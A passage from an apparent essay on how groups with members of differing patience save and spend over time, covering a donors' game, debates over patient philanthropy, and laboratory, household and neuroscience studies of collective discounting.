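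The outcome is inefficient because each donor ignores the value of their spending to the other. Spending falls sharply before the handover, even though both donors want more spending then. Under a joint plan that starts with a welfare weight of 0.20 on the patient donor and shifts the weights as for the twins, they would spend 10.8 in period 5 instead of 7.1. The patient donor would be as well off as before, and the impatient donor would gain the equivalent of 3% more spending in every period. With a slightly higher starting weight on the patient donor, both would gain.

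### The advantage of spending first

Without binding commitments, the impatient donor has a reason to abandon this schedule. At the start of period 4 they have 14.4 left, and the schedule has them spend 8.5 in that period and the rest in period 5. They would prefer to spend all 14.4 in period 4. The patient donor would then have to start spending a period early, because with logarithmic utility neither donor can tolerate a period with no spending.

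If the impatient donor commits first and the patient donor then responds, the impatient donor empties their fund even sooner. They spend 19.7, 16.6, 13.9 and 11.7 in periods 0 to 3, and the patient donor takes over in period 4, spending 5.2. Compared with simultaneous commitment, the impatient donor gains as much as they would from a 6% increase in spending in every period, and the patient donor loses as much as they would from a 7% cut. The patient donor's patience weakens their position because they cannot credibly refuse to support the cause once the other donor has run out of money.

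Trammell finds a single, inefficient equilibrium both when the donors commit simultaneously and when the impatient one commits first. If they instead choose their spending over time, in response to each other's past spending, there are many equilibria. Some are efficient, but as in the fish war, nothing in the model ensures that the donors will reach an efficient one.

### What waiting is worth to a small donor

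Patience matters most when the patient donor has only a small share of the money. In the next table, the donors commit simultaneously. The table compares how much the patient donor's fund adds to their own discounted utility under the best schedule with how much it adds if they spend 30% of the fund each period, as the impatient donor would.

| Patient donor's fund | Impatient donor's fund | Periods of waiting | Benefit of the best schedule ÷ benefit of spending 30% |
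|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 90 | 12 | 31 |
| 1 | 99 | 18 | 231 |

If a patient donor with 1% of the money spends it at the impatient donor's pace, total spending is 1% higher in every period. If they instead wait 18 periods, their fund grows to 27, while the impatient donor has almost nothing left. The patient donor then supports the whole cause. Trammell shows that the ratio in the last column typically grows without limit as the patient donor's share approaches zero. A patient donor with a very small share would give up nearly their whole budget to be free to spend the rest patiently.

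A small impatient donor cannot speed up spending on a cause that a large patient donor also funds. Suppose the impatient donor has 1 and the patient donor has 99. If the impatient donor spends everything in period 0, the patient donor will cut their own spending that period from 5 to 4, and total spending will not change. A large impatient donor cannot offset a small patient donor's saving the same way, because the impatient donor already planned to spend very little in later periods and so has little to cut.

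These multiples depend on a large difference in patience, a return of 20% for ever, and a cause that can use money equally well at any date. With realistic rates, the waits can be extremely long. Trammell considers whether a donor who cares equally about all generations should invest for centuries, until their fund is a substantial share of the world's wealth.

### Who ends up in control

The two games start with the same resources, members and rate of growth, but the stocks move in opposite directions.

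| Period | Fish stock | Total catch | Donors' combined funds | Total spending on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 34.9 | 11.3 | 131.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 252.2 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 934.8 | 46.7 |

The patient donor gains control because nobody else can draw on what they save, just as the patient member comes to own nearly everything when members have separate accounts. The patient donor avoids the losses that members share in the fishing ground, although the impatient donor still takes advantage of the patient donor's saving by spending sooner. The impatient donor also benefits after running out of money. In period 20 the cause receives 46.7, while an impatient member who started with a private account of 50 would have only 0.5 to consume.

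Neither composite ever makes a plan as a whole. The fishers keep to their individual plans because each correctly foresees what the other will take. The donors keep to theirs if they have bound themselves, but otherwise the impatient donor would depart from the schedule in period 4.

### Whether patient donors should wait

Patient philanthropy is the advice to invest money for decades or centuries before giving it away. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives the main argument for it. Market interest rates are partly a reward for waiting, because most people would rather have things sooner. A donor who cares equally about all dates can collect that reward without minding the wait. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell illustrates this with hundred-year leases on land. A lease costs about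 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone willing to wait a century for the land can buy it for about 10% of the full price.

Waiting to give does more good only if the fund grows faster than the cost of doing good. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares the average real return on shares over the past 125 years, 5.2% per year, with the growth of incomes at the top of the world's poorest tenth, 2.62% per year over the past 35. With logarithmic utility, a dollar does half as much good for someone whose income has doubled, so a donor who waited a century at these rates would do about 12 times as much good as by giving now. The essay's author notes in a comment that the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes assumes that the value of extra income falls faster, with θ = 1.59 in the family of utility functions introduced earlier. The multiple then drops to 2.6, and adding a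 1% chance of losing the fund each year makes waiting slightly worse than giving now.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives them $10 billion today and they earn 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion in a century, the same as if the donor had invested it for them. If they prefer to spend it on food or medicine, presumably that helps them more. In a comment on the essay, Trammell replies that people care too little about their own future and their descendants, so a donor who wants what is best for all of them should be more patient than they are. This position is coherent, but it requires overruling the living recipients for the sake of people not yet born, much as Feng and Ke's planner may overrule everyone present.

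The essay's other main objection is that saving a life may cost more later. Saving a life through GiveWell's top charities costs at most about $5,500, so $10 billion saves 1.8 million lives today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only 1.2 million. Waiting would save more lives if the cost stayed below about $4.8 million. Nobody knows how fast those countries will grow, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it shows that high returns alone do not justify waiting. The best opportunities may also disappear as other donors take them. But later donors will know more. Trammell points out that nobody could have known two hundred years ago that bed nets prevent malaria.

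For some causes, the timing of spending may matter more than the return on investing. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that if AI is likely to transform society within about a decade, donors should not miss the chance to spend now. AI might cause a catastrophe that early spending could help prevent, or make everyone so rich that later giving achieves little. He added that AI might also raise returns or help institutions stay true to their purpose, which would favour saving. If the transformation is more than a decade away, he considered it unclear whether spending or saving is better.

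The law also affects how long a donor can wait. Britain and the United States seem to allow at least some patient philanthropy, although the critical essay cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the claim that it is illegal in most Western democracies. According to The Conversation's *Dead billionaires whose foundations are thriving today can thank Henry VIII*, an old rule of English law generally ends a person's control over property within 21 years of a death, but exempts charities. Trammell adds that charitable trusts in both countries can avoid the 5% annual payout required of many American foundations.

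There is a reasonable case for payout requirements. Galle, a legal scholar, asks what justifies public support for charities that spend slowly, given that American donors can usually deduct the full gift from their taxes immediately, no matter when the charity spends it. But a payout rule can harm the cause in the long run. If the patient donor in the running example must spend at least 5% of their fund every period, total spending in period 0 rises from 17.0 to 21.3. From period 8 on, total spending is 26% lower than it would be without the rule.

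A fund that waits for centuries must also survive that long. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three main ways a donor's resources could become worthless: a catastrophe that ends civilization, expropriation, and value drift, in which later trustees stop pursuing the founder's aims. Trammell tentatively estimated the combined rate of drift and expropriation at 0.5% per year, or an average life of about 200 years, from a cursory survey of institutions that had clear values and were intended to last. The true rate could easily be several times higher, because it is hard to judge when an institution has abandoned its values.

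In the donors' game, whether the patient donor should wait depends on how this risk compares with the difference in patience. If the patient donor loses a fraction p of their fund each period and the impatient donor loses nothing, the patient donor should still wait as long as 0.95 × (1 − p) is above 0.70, which allows losses of up to 26% per period. A donor who does not discount at all, among others who discount by 2% a year, can tolerate losses of only about 2% a year. Trammell's estimate is below that, but a rate four times as high would remove the advantage of waiting.

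The risk may also increase as a fund grows. Trammell gives the example of waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments that came to control an estimated 10–30% of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. Many lasted a long time and carried out their missions, but expropriation and the First World War eventually ended them. Dividing the money among many small funds might make it a less obvious target, although a government could still tax or seize them all. The critical essay argues that countries would almost certainly ban patient philanthropy if it produced the concentrations of wealth its advocates project, and that they would be right to do so. If others can take from a fund whenever it becomes large, it is more like the fishing ground than a protected account, and the patient donor has less reason to save just as the fund becomes large enough to make a difference.

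## How couples, laboratory groups and brains choose between now and later

The composites so far have followed rules that economists wrote for them. Real couples and committees may follow none of these rules, so researchers have studied household budgets, laboratory groups and brain activity. Some studies measure how long a composite will wait or where it puts its savings, while others look only for present bias or broken plans. We can infer little about either kind of result from the other. In the running example, the household that recalculates every day abandons all its plans, yet its stock grows by nearly 10% per period.

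### Choosing for members with assigned discount factors

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested their prediction that anyone who adds up the utilities of group members with different discount factors will be present-biased. They asked 60 subjects at a Los Angeles laboratory to choose on behalf of groups.

Jackson and Yariv assigned discount factors instead of using real delays. A subject who is due money later can still borrow or draw on savings to consume today, so a choice between real payment dates may reflect an interest rate rather than patience. Subjects may also be present-biased themselves, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of combining several people's preferences. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods, and a member with a factor of 0.9 earned 1 cent for a token of the first colour, 0.9 cents for the second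 and 0.81 for the third. Most subjects saw only the resulting payoffs, to spare them the arithmetic. In control sessions, subjects who saw the tokens and factors made statistically indistinguishable choices.

Each subject made 38 choices between payoffs for a group of three. Each earned the payoff that a randomly matched partner had chosen for one of the three members. Two of the choices were as follows.

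| Option | Member with factor 0.2 | Member with factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the subjects took the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second, as someone who adds up the payoffs would. Across three such pairs of choices, Jackson and Yariv classified 75% of the subjects as present-biased and only one as time consistent. The others were biased towards the future or reversed their choices in both directions.

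The finding that 59 of 60 subjects were inconsistent is weaker evidence than it seems, because subjects counted as consistent only if they answered alike in all three pairs. Someone choosing at random would do that only one time in eight. The 75% figure is better evidence, since careless answers would produce reversals in both directions.

Just under a third of subjects chose as if they cared only about the total, and most of the others also gave some weight to equality. A minority cared mainly about equality, and those subjects tended to reverse their choices in both directions. In additional sessions, Jackson and Yariv had groups vote on streams and often found the cycles that their theory of majority voting predicts.

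Millner and Heal object that the experiment did not test time consistency, because every subject chose only once between fixed streams. A test would have to let subjects choose, give the group its first-period payoff, and then ask them to choose again between what remained of the two streams. Millner and Heal think the experiment gives strong evidence only against stationarity, the property that delaying two streams equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

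The objection is correct, and the table shows why it matters. Two subjects who give identical answers in the laboratory can behave differently later. Suppose both plan to take the 160 tokens, and one period passes. A subject who still gives the two members equal weight now prefers the earlier tokens and abandons the plan. If the weights instead shift in proportion to the discount factors, as they did for the twins Ada and Bertha, the impatient member's weight drops to 18%. The later tokens are then worth 124 on average and the earlier ones 105, so the subject keeps to the plan.

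The experiment therefore shows that people who choose for a mixed group usually favour the present on the day they are asked. It does not show whether they would abandon a plan, and it provides no evidence about how much a group saves, because nothing in it accumulates.

### What Spanish couples bought

In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) looked for the effects of different discount rates in what households bought. They used a Spanish survey from 1985 to 1997 in which the adults of each household kept a spending diary for one week in every quarter. Their sample was 2,083 married couples with four consecutive quarters of data. They sorted the couples' purchases into eight groups of goods, treating petrol and household services such as heating as shared and the other six groups, which included food and clothing, as private.

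They did not assume any particular utility function. Instead, they asked whether there was any function and any discount factor that would make a household's purchases the best it could afford. For a household with a single factor β, this means finding a utility number u for each quarter such that, for any two quarters s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ (cost of basket s at quarter t's prices − cost of basket t at those prices) / βᵗ⁻¹

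where prices are discounted by the market interest rate. The right-hand side is what it would have cost to buy the other basket in quarter t, converted into utility. If the other basket was better by more than that, the household should have bought it. For a given β a computer can quickly check whether suitable numbers exist, and Adams and colleagues tried quarterly factors from 0.90 to 1.

A very permissive model would pass this test whatever people bought. To correct for this, the researchers also generated random purchases for each household and recorded how often the model fit them. Predictive success is the share of real households that fit the model minus the share of random ones that do. A score of zero means the model does no better on real couples than on random spending.

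| Model of the couple | Real couples that fit | Random spending that fits | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discount rate, fixed welfare weights | 14% | 15% | −0.01 |
| One discount rate, weights can change once | 63% | 67% | −0.04 |
| One discount rate, weights can change three times | 98% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Two discount rates, fixed welfare weights | 97% | 41% | 0.57 |

The model in which the spouses have different discount rates and never renegotiate did far better than the others. The model with a single rate still did poorly after allowing for errors in recorded prices or quantities. It did somewhat better for 189 people who lived alone, with a score of 0.14, as one would expect if its poor fit for couples comes partly from combining two people.

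About three-quarters of the couples that fit the model needed a gap of only 0.02 or less between the spouses' quarterly discount factors, or roughly 8% a year. Couples with older or better-educated household heads needed smaller gaps, and couples in which the wife worked needed larger ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that badly matched couples separate, or that older people have had longer to find a partner like themselves. However, these household characteristics explain less than a tenth of the variation in the gap, and the data cannot show which spouse was more patient.

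The score of 0.57 probably overstates how well the winning model performs. The survey does not record who ate the food or wore the clothes, so the test can divide the private goods between the spouses in whatever way makes the model fit. It can divide random purchases just as freely. But when a real couple fitted the model, the researchers tested that couple's random purchases only with gaps up to the smallest one the couple needed, whereas they allowed the couple any gap up to 0.10. The model also assumes that couples foresee prices perfectly and can borrow and lend freely.

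Adams and colleagues attribute households' time inconsistency to different discount rates. By contrast, Millner and Heal take the same result to mean that nearly all the couples carried out a single plan, like the household that sets its weights once, and did not recalculate every day.

Millner and Heal are right about what the model implies, but a year is too short to show that couples honour such a bargain. With discount factors of 1 and 0.98 and equal weights in the first quarter, the patient spouse's weight reaches only 51.5% by the fourth. The impatient spouse has lost little influence by then and has little reason to reopen the agreement. The study provides evidence about consumption over time, but almost none about whether the patient spouse eventually gains control of the couple's savings.

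### Groups that wait longer than their members would

In experiments where group members talk, vote or choose for one another, the groups are often more patient than their individual members, which the theory did not predict.

In *Discounting for You, Me and We*, Shapiro (2010) offered participants in Ahmedabad, India, most of them low-income women, choices between earlier and later payments. They chose for themselves, for a randomly selected partner, and jointly in pairs and groups of four. The weekly discount factors were about 2 percentage points higher when people chose for a partner or in a pair than when they chose for themselves, and about 4 points higher in groups of four. The difference was larger when one payment was immediate. Shapiro also found inconclusive evidence that groups reversed their choices less often.

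In the experiment by Denant-Boemont and colleagues, 60 people in Rennes attended three sessions four weeks apart. They stated what earlier payment they would value as much as €100 four or eight weeks later. They also answered in fixed, randomly formed groups of five, with €500 to share equally. Before each group decision, members saw one another's proposed answers in four straw polls. They then voted, and the median vote became the group's answer.

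The researchers called an answer patient only if it showed no discounting at all, which meant accepting no less than the full €100 at the earlier date.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Patient answers | 42.3% | 80.6% |
| Patient in at least four of six answers | 30.4% | 83.4% |
| Same impatience for short and long delays | 26.7% | 91.7% |
| Less impatience for longer delays | 58.3% | 0% |

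Unlike Jackson and Yariv's subjects, these groups chose between the same pair of payments again four weeks later, so the experiment tested whether they kept to their earlier choices. The groups did not significantly violate time consistency, stationarity or time invariance, while individuals violated each property on at least one measure. Individuals departed significantly from time consistency only by becoming more patient as the payments drew near, which is the opposite of what present bias would produce.

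The groups' consistency is less impressive than it seems, because a group that demands the full €500 every time automatically satisfies all three properties. The lists of payments did not allow anyone to demand more. The experiment therefore cannot show how consistent the groups would have been if they had discounted the future. The participants had also agreed in advance to attend three sessions over eight weeks, so they may have been unusually good at planning, but this should affect their individual and group answers alike.

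Denant-Boemont and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which couples were more patient deciding together than alone, but still violated stationarity.

### Why a discussion is not a sum

Adding up fixed preferences cannot fully explain these results, because something that happened in the groups changed people's answers. When the choice is between two dated payments, a weighted sum of the members' utilities gives a discount factor between the lowest and the highest in the group. Yet Shapiro reports that some groups made more patient and more consistent decisions than any of their members had made alone. Denant-Boemont and colleagues also simulated a planner who combined the members' individual answers, and the planner's choices were about as inconsistent as the individuals' own.

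Shapiro's explanation is altruism. People may be tempted by money that they will receive today, but not by money that someone else will receive. Suppose that everyone values their own money at 0.80 after a week's delay and other people's at 0.95, and cares half as much about each other person as about themselves. Someone deciding for a pair then uses the average

(0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) / 1.5 = 0.85

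and someone deciding for a group of four uses 0.89. The group is more patient than its members even though they are all equally impatient, and the effect grows with the size of the group, as it did in Ahmedabad. The welfare weights in the earlier sections cannot reproduce this, because they give each member one discount factor regardless of who receives the money.

The effect might be weaker between people who know each other. Shapiro suggests that two friends on a diet could just as easily order each other chocolate cake. The experiment offers some evidence that people who knew each other made choices closer to what the other would have chosen, but they were also more patient in general, so the result is inconclusive.

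Members may also follow one another. In Rennes, 54% of group decisions were more patient than the member's own answer and 8% were less patient. No participant who was usually impatient alone got their preferred outcome in most of the group's decisions. When only two of the five members began with a patient answer, the group still chose one 36% of the time. Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe this as a bandwagon effect. The full €500 is also an obvious figure for members to settle on when they all want to agree, which would favour patience for reasons unrelated to how they discount the future.

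In *Collective Intertemporal Decisions and Heterogeneity in Groups*, Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter (2021) varied how much each member of a three-person group stood to gain by waiting. Groups were again more patient than individuals, and the difference came from groups in which at least one member stood to gain a lot. Such a member has good reason to argue for waiting, and the others may find that argument hard to counter. Unlike in the disputes in the earlier sections, the members had different payoffs and not just different attitudes to delay.

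Anyone with savings is better off taking €100 in four weeks than €95 tomorrow, since no bank pays 5% a month. Discussion may help groups notice this without making their members care more about the future. In that case, the result would carry over to a household's choice of investments but not to its willingness to give up consumption.

### Health workers and real effort

Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, avoided this difficulty by asking about work instead of money. Their 425 subjects, female community health workers in Pakistan, had to divide household visits between two days that were a week apart. The workers could not borrow visits as they could money, so postponing a visit meant postponing the effort.

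The workers decided both alone and in randomly formed pairs. A week before the first working day, they divided their visits between the two days at 15 exchange rates. At one rate, for example, each visit on the first day saved 0.8 of a visit on the second. They made the same 15 decisions again on the first working day, and the researchers then put one of the 30 decisions into effect. Because the workers decided twice about the same two days, this is the kind of test Millner and Heal ask for.

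When the first day arrived, individuals assigned it about 9% fewer visits than they had planned, and pairs assigned it about 13% fewer. Pairs kept to their plans less closely, as one would expect if they were adding up different preferences each time. A pair's present bias depended mostly on its more biased member, but also on how much the members differed in discount rate and bargaining power.

Chaudhry and Hussain note that their result contradicts earlier findings, and they attribute the difference to the earlier studies' use of money and self-formed groups. The second explanation does not fit the Rennes experiment, where the groups were also random. The use of money rather than effort seems the more likely cause. The contradiction is also only partial, because patience and present bias differ and a group could have more of both. The policy brief gives no margin of error for the gap between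 9% and 13%, so its exact size is uncertain.

The finding concerns present bias, but it has some relevance to investment, because doing unpleasant work early is a sacrifice now for relief later. On this evidence, having two people decide when to do the work makes them more likely to put it off.

### Kenyan couples and their bank accounts

The most direct evidence on saving comes from Simone Schaner's 2015 study of married couples in rural Kenya, *Do Opposites Detract?* Schaner measured both spouses' patience and offered each couple a joint bank account and an individual account for each spouse, with randomly assigned interest rates. To earn the largest total return, a couple should put its savings in the account with the highest rate.

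Couples with similar discount factors largely chose the accounts that paid the most interest. Couples whose factors differed used individual accounts more and hardly responded to differences in interest rates. As a result, they gave up significantly more interest.

Each spouse may have acted sensibly even though the couple lost money. Suppose the joint account pays 10% and an individual account pays 2%. If the patient spouse expects the other to withdraw a tenth of any joint savings, each 100 put in the joint account will leave 0.9 × 110 = 99, compared with 102 in the individual account. The joint account has the same drawback as a shared fishing ground, and the individual account protects its owner's savings but earns the couple less. In the running example, separate accounts were better for both members than sharing their consumption equally, but every account in that example earned the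 same return.

Schaner assigned the interest rates at random but could not assign the spouses' patience, so couples who differ in patience may also differ from other couples in trust or education. Chaudhry and Hussain, citing Schaner, add that if people tend to marry partners like themselves, some measured differences in patience may be mistakes by people with less financial knowledge, who might also be more likely to choose the wrong account. Schaner's study is still good evidence that mismatched couples save inefficiently, but it does not show that the patient spouse ends up in control.

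### Two systems in one brain

A single person might also be a composite of this kind. A member who cares only about the present and one who discounts exponentially together produce quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues proposed in *Science* that the human brain has two such parts.

Volunteers in a brain scanner chose between smaller gift certificates sooner and larger ones later. Areas that respond to rewards, including the ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the certificates was available the same day. Areas associated with deliberate reasoning, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, were active regardless of the dates. These areas were relatively more active when volunteers chose the later certificate over an immediate one.

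Shapiro cites this experiment to support the idea that people are more patient on behalf of others. If the reward areas respond less when the immediate money goes to someone else, the areas associated with patient choices would have more influence on the decision. Shapiro did not scan anyone's brain, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged the two-system account in *Nature Neuroscience*. Their volunteers chose between $20 now and larger sums after delays of up to six months. From these choices, Kable and Glimcher worked out how much each volunteer valued every delayed sum, and compared this with activity in the brain areas that account considered impatient. Activity and valuation fell together as the delay grew, slowly in patient people and quickly in impatient ones. If those areas valued only immediate rewards, their activity should have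 fallen much faster than the volunteer's valuation.

This gives McClure's result another explanation. People value an immediate certificate more than a delayed one of the same size, so an area that tracks overall value will also be more active when an immediate certificate is on offer. The dispute continued in 2007, when McClure and colleagues found a similar division between brain areas in thirsty volunteers choosing between squirts of juice or water a few minutes apart.

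Kable and Glimcher's evidence counts strongly against the claim that these particular areas form an impatient member of the mind, but it does not rule out a composite mind. If the brain combined several valuations before they reached these areas, activity there would match the person's choices, just as a household's total consumption follows the household's objective rather than any one member's. Both experiments concern how the brain produces impatience or present bias, and neither shows how a person comes to save more or less over the years.

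### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Paul Masset and colleagues, found that individual dopamine neurons discount the future at different rates. The activity of these neurons signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it now expects or receives. In the standard model, they all use the same discount factor.

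Masset and colleagues recorded from individual dopamine neurons in mice. In one task, smells indicated how many seconds a mouse would wait for a reward. Every neuron responded less to smells that signaled a longer wait, but the response fell much faster in some neurons than in others. The researchers also measured the neurons' discount factors in a second task, where the mouse approached a reward along a virtual track. Neurons with a high factor in one task tended to have a high factor in the other, which suggests that the factor is a property of the cell rather than the task.

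Averaging the responses of such neurons produces the same pattern as combining the preferences of household members. If half the neurons have a discount factor of 0.9 per second and half have 0.5, the average response falls by 30% over the first second of delay and by 24% over the next. Masset and colleagues therefore offer their result as a possible basis for the non-exponential discounting that psychologists observe in people and animals.

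They also show that a learner benefits from having several discount factors. One neuron's response cannot distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later, but comparing several neurons can, because delay reduces their responses by different amounts. The neurons may therefore be more like instruments that measure the same future at different ranges than like members with rival interests. The recordings do not show how the rest of the brain weights these signals in making a choice, and waiting a few seconds for a reward is very different from deciding how much to save.
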